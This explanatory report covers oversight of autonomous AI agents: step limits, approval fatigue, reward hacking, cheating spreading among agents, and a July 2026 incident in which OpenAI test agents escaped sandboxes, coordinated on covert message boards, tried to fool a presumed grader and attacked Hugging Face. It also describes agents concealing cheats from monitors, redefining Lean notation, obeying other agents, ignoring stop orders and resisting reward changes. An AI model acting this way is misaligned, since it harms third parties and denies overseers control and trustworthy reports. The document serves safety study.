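Regulators also cannot collect evidence about "all" sequences. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10⁴⁹ sequences of 49 steps, so regulators would have to rely on samples. If n independent runs pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean runs would therefore rule out a rate much above one in a thousand, which may be acceptable when the risk is broken software but is far too weak when the risk is extinction. Osogami adds that an agent might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

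Osogami leaves open which actions should count toward an agent's limit, which matters because a single command can start a program that does thousands of things. When several agents share a task, he would count their actions together as an "action graph", and allow a graph of size N only once graphs of size N − 1 have proved strongly acceptable. Otherwise, 20 agents could complete a 1,000-step task by taking 50 steps each, with every agent staying within its own limit. A central controller could keep the joint count, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

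Under the proposal, developers or deployers would submit a description of the permitted actions, the maximum number of unsupervised steps and how they count them, and evidence that shorter sequences of steps are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own steps and shut down at the limit, but a counter in the software around it would be easier to trust. He intends and expects the procedure to slow the growth of autonomy.

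### How errors accumulate

The more steps an agent takes without review, the more likely it is to make a serious error before anyone checks its work. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 5% for 50 steps and about 63% for 1,000.

Splitting the 1,000-step run into 20 blocks of 50 helps because a person reviews the work after each block and can catch an error before the agent builds as many as 950 more steps on it. The split doesn't make errors any rarer, and the chance of at least one during the run is still 63%.

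Real errors are rarely independent. A coding agent that misreads the bug report may get many later steps wrong for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of runs begin with a misreading and then have a 10% chance of error at every step, while all other runs are free of errors. The average is still 0.1% per step, but now only about 1% of 1,000-step runs contain an error. Shorter blocks barely change that figure, because a run that begins with a misreading almost always contains an error within its first 50 steps. They do reduce the damage, since such a run contains about 5 errors by step 50 and about 100 by step 1,000.

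Errors may also become more likely as a run goes on, for instance because earlier mistakes mislead the agent. If the chance of an error per step rises steadily from 0.1% at the start to 1% at step 1,000, about 6% of runs go wrong in the first 50 steps, close to the 5% in the original example. Someone extrapolating from those first 50 steps would expect about 71% of 1,000-step runs to fail, but more than 99% would. A good record over 50 steps is therefore weak evidence of reliability over 1,000, which supports Osogami's caution about extending runs in small increments.

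### Measuring agency inside a model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting agency itself and measuring it inside the model. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking) and goal persistence (how far it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail).

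As a model processes text, its layers pass on long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads some property off those numbers. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on multi-step scenarios for each dimension of agency. One probe would read the current level, and another would supply a direction v in which to push the activations h:

h ← h + αv

A controller would adjust α, the size of the push, until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might run with low rigidity and independence but high persistence. Regulators could require agency tests before release, set stricter limits in sensitive fields and ban any system above a hard ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings.

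Boddy and Joseph haven't tested this and say it needs empirical validation. They rely on a 2024 study by Chen and co-authors, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The study is decent evidence that probes can find what a model has inferred about a person in a conversation, but much weaker evidence that they can measure how persistently a model will pursue a goal over hundreds of steps.

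A legal ceiling would also need a unit that represents the same change in behaviour in every model. Boddy and Joseph define one unit of push as a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's reading on a set of calibration tasks, but that shift might correspond to a large behavioural difference in one model and a slight one in another. A low ceiling might also make agents less useful, since a coding agent needs persistence to try a second repair when the first one fails.

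### Ordinary limits

Most limits in use today are simpler. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited what it did.

Narrow access means giving the agent only the files, accounts and network connections that its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch, but it would have been unnecessary if Claude's account had lacked the power to grant that role. Narrow access also requires upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe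 but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Approval makes the most sense before acts that no one can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Some acts can be off limits altogether. Anthropic designed its automatic check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

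Time and spending caps limit the total damage an agent can do without requiring anyone to judge single actions. A cap of two hours and $50, for example, would stop a coding agent that keeps retrying the same failed repair. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines such caps with a scale of autonomy. An agent may act alone only within a "bounded authority envelope", and value limits can apply even to the proposals of an agent that has no power to carry them out. Claude Code also caps the number of blocked actions. If its automatic check blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

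Finally, a named person should be able to stop the run by a means that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. A typed instruction is only more text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it, but ending the program or revoking its passwords works whatever the model does. The person should be named because, when several people could intervene, each may assume that another is watching.

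Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, would extend such outside rules to whole groups of agents. They doubt that training alone can guarantee good behaviour, since a model may learn a goal its developers didn't intend, or override its safety rules when they obstruct a goal. Agents that behave well alone may also collude when they interact, as in market simulations where agents have divided up products among themselves without being told to. Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors would watch the agents as they run and apply rewards and sanctions, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best option.

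The paper presents this as a theory. Its incentives are probably less dependable than access limits, because a fine deters an agent only if the agent's choices respond to fines, while an agent without an account's password can't use the account either way.

### How carefully people review requests

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is a safeguard only if the person reads the requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

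Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no stake in the project, so developers may well be more careful with their own code. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers often approve agents' actions without close review in their own work. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to review requests less closely, and for most types of action, those working on safety-critical systems approved requests without close review more often than others did. These are self-reports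 from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but respondents had little apparent reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't reveal what the action would do. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but the request doesn't show what is in the script.

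More approval requests can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests and reads each carefully with one who receives hundreds, is tired by the three-hundredth, and approves a malicious action along with the routine ones.

Yan's experiment suggests that asking people to write rules in advance does not solve this. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. For a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven, and people still approved 46% of them. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" and blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose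 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the resulting requests. Not every approval was a mistake, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a strong sense of control.

Anthropic's catch rates allow a rough estimate of how much review would help in the example of 1,000 steps with independent errors. Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every 50 steps. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of faulty blocks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 58%, only slightly lower than the 63% with no review. If the reviewer catches 89%, the chance falls to about 10%. Both rates were measured on single planted commands, so they may not hold for blocks of ordinary work.

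People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny. It therefore seems sensible to save people's attention for plans and irreversible acts, and to leave routine commands to access limits and automatic checks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. However, users then depend on an automatic reviewer they didn't choose for routine commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that in commercial agents such a reviewer is often the only alternative to constant requests, and that users may have little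 or no control over it.

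## What different reward signals teach a model

Permissions limit what an agent may do, while the reward signal shapes what it tends to do. That signal is usually a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Training on the proxy gives roughly the right result as long as the behavior that scores well is also what the developer wants. If other behavior scores well too, training can teach the model to do that instead, which is called reward hacking.

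If one attempt in a thousand passes the tests through a lucky trick, the optimisation step makes that trick more likely, just as it would a real fix. The available tricks depend on the reward signal.

### User approval and engagement

A thumbs-up measures whether a user liked a reply soon after reading it, not whether the reply was true or how the advice turned out. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that it also doesn't record the user's reasons. Someone may prefer a reply because it is more accurate, cautious or polite, or just shorter. Training on such scores can therefore favour replies that are fluent or reassuring but false.

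This seems to have happened to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff saw that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

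The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes affecting things like memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The case is decent evidence that rewarding approval can push a model toward flattery, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks rather than the other changes.

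OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of signal. A small group of users tried the update first and seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy, the researchers' term for telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over their impressions. If users' approval is both the reward and the release test, flattery improves both results, so the test can't catch it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

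Engagement covers a longer period and measures how much people use a product, such as how long they stay and how often they return. It includes people who never leave a rating, but it doesn't measure whether the time did them any good. Someone who solves a problem in two minutes and leaves counts for less than someone who talks to the chatbot all evening. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns about sycophantic behaviour, but an over-reliant user scores well on most measures of engagement.

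Engagement can also affect a model without being part of its training reward. OpenAI compares usage patterns as well as ratings in trials with small groups of users, so a version that people use more may have a better chance of release. Choosing between versions this way is a slower form of the selection that happens in training. OpenAI doesn't say whether usage figures favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

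### Automatic checks

An automatic check measures whether an output passes a fixed procedure. Zhou and colleagues consider such checks highly effective where success is clear, as in mathematics and code. But the checks miss whatever the procedure leaves out, and an agent may be able to interfere with the procedure. Coding agents have passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers, rewriting the test files, and exploiting the grading program.

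Agents can fool even a proof checker, which verifies every step. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents did this while working on problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The grader's filter blocked only four Lean commands, and the command for defining new notation wasn't among them. An agent could therefore change what the symbols in a theorem meant, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text, and the grader accepted the proof. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

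The weakness was in the software around the proof language, which didn't check that the symbols still had their usual meaning. A verifiable reward is reliable only if the whole system that computes it is reliable.

### When cheating pays

Developers can respond by looking for cheats and punishing them. Whether this works depends on how many they catch.

Suppose that a coding agent passes the tests 30% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats. A passed test suite earns 1. A monitor detects a share d of all cheats, and a detected cheat earns zero minus a penalty c. On average, cheating earns 0.9(1 − d) − cd, so training favours it when

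0.9(1 − d) − cd > 0.3

Collecting the terms in d gives

d < 0.6 / (0.9 + c)

With no penalty (c = 0), cheating has the higher expected reward unless the monitor catches at least two-thirds of cheats. A penalty as large as the reward for passing (c = 1) lowers that threshold to 0.6/1.9, or about 32%, so the developer can manage with a monitor that catches less than half as many cheats.

But this treats all cheats as equally easy to detect. Suppose the monitor catches half of the agent's attempts to delete a failing test but only a tenth of its attempts to hide the expected answers in code that looks general.

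| Behaviour | Share detected | Average reward, c = 0 | Average reward, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | n/a | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deleting the failing test | 50% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Hiding the answers in the code | 10% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The penalty makes the obvious cheat less rewarding than honest work, but the hidden cheat still earns more than twice as much as honest work. The penalty also increases the hidden cheat's advantage over the obvious one from 0.36 to 0.76. Each percentage-point drop in a cheat's chance of detection adds 0.009 to its average reward without a penalty and 0.019 with c = 1. The penalty therefore discourages cheating overall, but it gives a model that still cheats a stronger incentive to choose cheats the monitor misses.

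A larger penalty helps only up to a point. The penalty must exceed 5.1 for the hidden cheat to earn less reward on average than honest work. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 2% of honest work, a penalty of 5.1 reduces the average reward for honest work to about 0.19, and the hidden cheat again earns more. The developer would then have to raise the penalty to about 6.5. If the monitor flags a subtle cheat no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough, because raising it lowers the average reward for honest work at least as much as for the cheat.

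Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that never finds the hidden cheat won't learn it. The arithmetic leaves out this point in the developer's favour, but experiments suggest that the problem is real. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which penalising only a model's final actions led it to conceal its cheating, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks. Penalising a model's reasoning text has had a similar effect.

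### Cheating among agents that share work

What a check accepts can affect a model's behaviour even after training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using released models with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were instructed not to cheat on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

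Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence, which told the teams that code had to pass the visible tests to be accepted but didn't give them permission to cheat. When agents working alone got the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams that didn't get it cheated in only 4 of 68.

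Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying less than one might expect. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected".

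Vaid considers two explanations. Other agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that passes. Permission would explain why labels make a difference, and learning the method would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. Both probably happen. If so, a company should remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as reject it, because agents can still see the method after it is rejected.

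Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But a warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated.

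It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed a great deal. When it could see an accepted cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it's still unclear which company's models are more honest. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how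 often it starts in ordinary work.

### From cheating to seeking reward

A model that cheats in training might learn a few separate tricks or a broader tendency to do whatever scores well. The broader tendency would be much more worrying because it could show up in situations the model wasn't trained on. Vaid cites a November 2025 report from Anthropic that reward hacking learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks.

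In 2026, Anthropic tested this at a larger scale by training a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that researchers knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It went ahead even after describing a target as real. One of the simulations was based on the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

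The same model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would have scored well. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. This is reassuring because it suggests a fairly narrow goal, but it also means that an ordinary test of behaviour, with no visible score, could easily miss the problem. The experiment deliberately used flawed environments, so it doesn't measure how Anthropic's released models behave. Anthropic regards it as a plausible picture of a training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking, and tentatively concludes that reward hacking may have contributed to recent security incidents.

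Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the same tendency in a more ordinary training run. The project was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The researchers define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

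To measure the tendency, they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one way of writing a loop in code, while the user or developer prefers another. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If f is the first style of loop, the measure is

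grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the preferences are reversed)

If the first copy used f in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two copies matters because one copy alone might write more of these loops just from being trained on so much text about them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the corresponding gaps between other parties, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. The researchers also tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether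 it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second, weaker reward hacker showed a much smaller change. The main result still comes from a single training run of a model that is now old, and safety training might reduce the effect. But it is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader in particular. It also makes good scores on honesty tests harder to interpret, since a model that tells the truth because it expects a grader to reward truth will pass along with one that would tell the truth anyway.

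### Outcomes in the world

Rewards based on real-world outcomes, which Silver and Sutton favour, avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's opinion of the agent's work.

An outcome measure captures only the result that someone chose to record, as it stood when they recorded it. Zhou and colleagues note that many consequences are delayed or only partly visible, and that agents rewarded for efficiency may ignore whether an action is reversible or harms third parties. An outcome measure also doesn't explain why the result occurred. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay responding to Silver and Sutton, compares three kinds of feedback a coding agent could get after a mistake. A failed test shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why and what to do instead. A single number conveys only that something is wrong.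 Gaps in such a measure can also teach bad habits, as when Cursor's coding agent learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

That mistake did little harm and was easy to fix. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that such mistakes become catastrophic when the agent is capable enough. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases its reward but makes a disastrous blackout more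 likely. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause this harm because it would struggle to get a change accepted.

In the formal version, r* is what the designer really wants and r̂ is the proxy. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the course of action with the highest expected r̂. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two baselines:

- V₀ is the best expected result from acting with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor is useless but does little harm.
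- V̄ is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

They are interested in cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† somewhere between the two. The main theorem states that to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

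I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D measures how different two probabilities are, and it grows as the second one approaches zero, which roughly means that safe outcomes are rare. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify enough safe ones, roughly 1/p, that the agent can reach at least one of them.

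If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must then supply about 2.3 million bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could probably collect. If p is one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. They define an outcome as everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. They also think the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

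The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if similar outcomes are all equally possible or impossible to reach. But if a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running safely", a capable agent can nearly always reach something in it, and 1/p falls to nearly 1. How alarming the result is therefore depends on how well a proxy generalises, which the theorem doesn't establish. The theorem also concerns agents that fully maximise a fixed reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly maximising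 anything when people use it.

The first remedy Marklund and colleagues propose is to limit capability. Developers can do this by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation at which the agent does better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Developers can't use the law to find that level, and a limited agent can also do less good.

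The second remedy is for the agent to keep learning what people want while it works. The designer could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up further clues from its surroundings. The designer then doesn't need to specify everything at the start, but Marklund and colleagues do not determine when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

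### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton's own proposal resembles this second remedy. It places the user's goal above a reward function that selects and combines measurements from the world. The reward function changes as the user reacts to the results. Someone who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on daily steps. If they complain of sore knees, the reward could give more weight to rest. A small amount of feedback could then steer a large amount of independent learning. Silver and Sutton also think an agent that adapts this way could notice people's concern and correct its behaviour.

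Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future agents will learn mostly from experience. But he argues that the proposal leaves alignment unsolved, for two reasons. The first is reward hacking. If reward depends on the user expressing satisfaction, the agent earns just as much by getting that response through flattery, deception or pressure. Byrnes imagines an agent that earns a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. It would probably come to want the button pressed, and would take control of the button if it could.

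His second reason is that an agent may not learn the goal that the reward describes. Many reinforcement learning agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and the actual reward arrives only afterwards. The estimate can be wrong about a new kind of plan. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would trigger plenty of reward in the brain, but they decide against it beforehand, based on values they have already learned. An agent might similarly resist a change to its reward. A bad result usually corrects the estimate for next time, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself beyond the developer's control or edited its own reward function.

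Both sides can cite the GPT-4o case. User feedback rewarded flattery, as Byrnes would predict, but people noticed within days and reversed the change. Byrnes accepts that spotting a problem, changing the reward and retraining works well today, but he expects this to fail once agents can do things that no one can undo. OpenAI could restore the old model because GPT-4o had not done anything that prevented that.

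Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 2* adds that such failures will return because "RL reward functions are written in code, not in natural language". Developers can already partly avoid this by having a language model grade outputs against written principles. But Byrnes is describing future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and the grader is also a proxy that a capable agent might learn to fool.

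A more optimistic reply is that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that fakes its results isn't much use to customers. Byrnes expects companies to train away crude lying and cheating, but a fix that works in every case a company has tested may still fail in a more extreme one. He still guesses that a solution exists, partly because some very capable people have good values even though their brains also learn from reward.

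*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts most of Silver and Sutton's picture but finds the two-level scheme underspecified, because they don't explain which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two conflict. The essay also warns that an agent able to notice people's concern could learn which actions lead them to intervene, and hide those actions. It suggests that agents should learn from explanations and conversation as well as from scores, and should ask when something is unclear. That would probably help with misunderstandings like the sore knees. It would help much less with an agent that understands what the user wants but has learned that something else scores higher.

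## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. The case shows what can happen when badly chosen rewards are combined with loosely limited autonomy. It is unusually well documented because outside investigators read many of the agents' chains of thought.

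### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent software with a known flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they got in another way. OpenAI's grader, however, checked only whether the flag was correct.

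Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. Agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Many agents shared this service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them run for days, with far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer.

OpenAI ran the test with several safeguards off. It had disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it didn't run them on this test.

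About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. An OpenAI technical report says the company had trained the model for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### From a missing file to an attack

The trouble started in training, two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found notes like this and began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

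Staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

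On 8 July, agents set up new message boards. The main one began when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts (the records of what they did) to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it.

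Some agents thought that data on Hugging Face might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day, agents exploited flaws in the company's software to run commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. They got into dozens of servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

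Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of agents breaking into its internal research systems. Staff connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the models' behaviour to cheating that was rewarded, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and goals that agents adopted from each other.

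The cheating had earned rewards in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later searched the chains of thought from one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as the run went on. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack, which seems right, since a rising trend in one run doesn't prove the link.

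The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. An agent had no good way to stop, because an honest report that a task was impossible would have scored no better than any other failure.

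ExploitGym's developers think that even more of the tasks, 30–40% (at least 270), cannot be solved using the specified flaw. If they are right, models must have passed at least 70 of these tasks without using that flaw, and a grader that checks only the flag would not have detected this.

OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the models carried the habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. In the training run OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

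Agents also took orders from each other. One recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats they had seen a teammate get away with, but in this incident they also accepted instructions from agents they didn't know. Not all of them did, and one left the board after calling the activity "clearly unethical".

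The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" under the standing instructions and software that its products use. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and "can" suggests that 100x is a best case. But even a much smaller drop would be important, because it would come from changing the model's instructions and software, without retraining.

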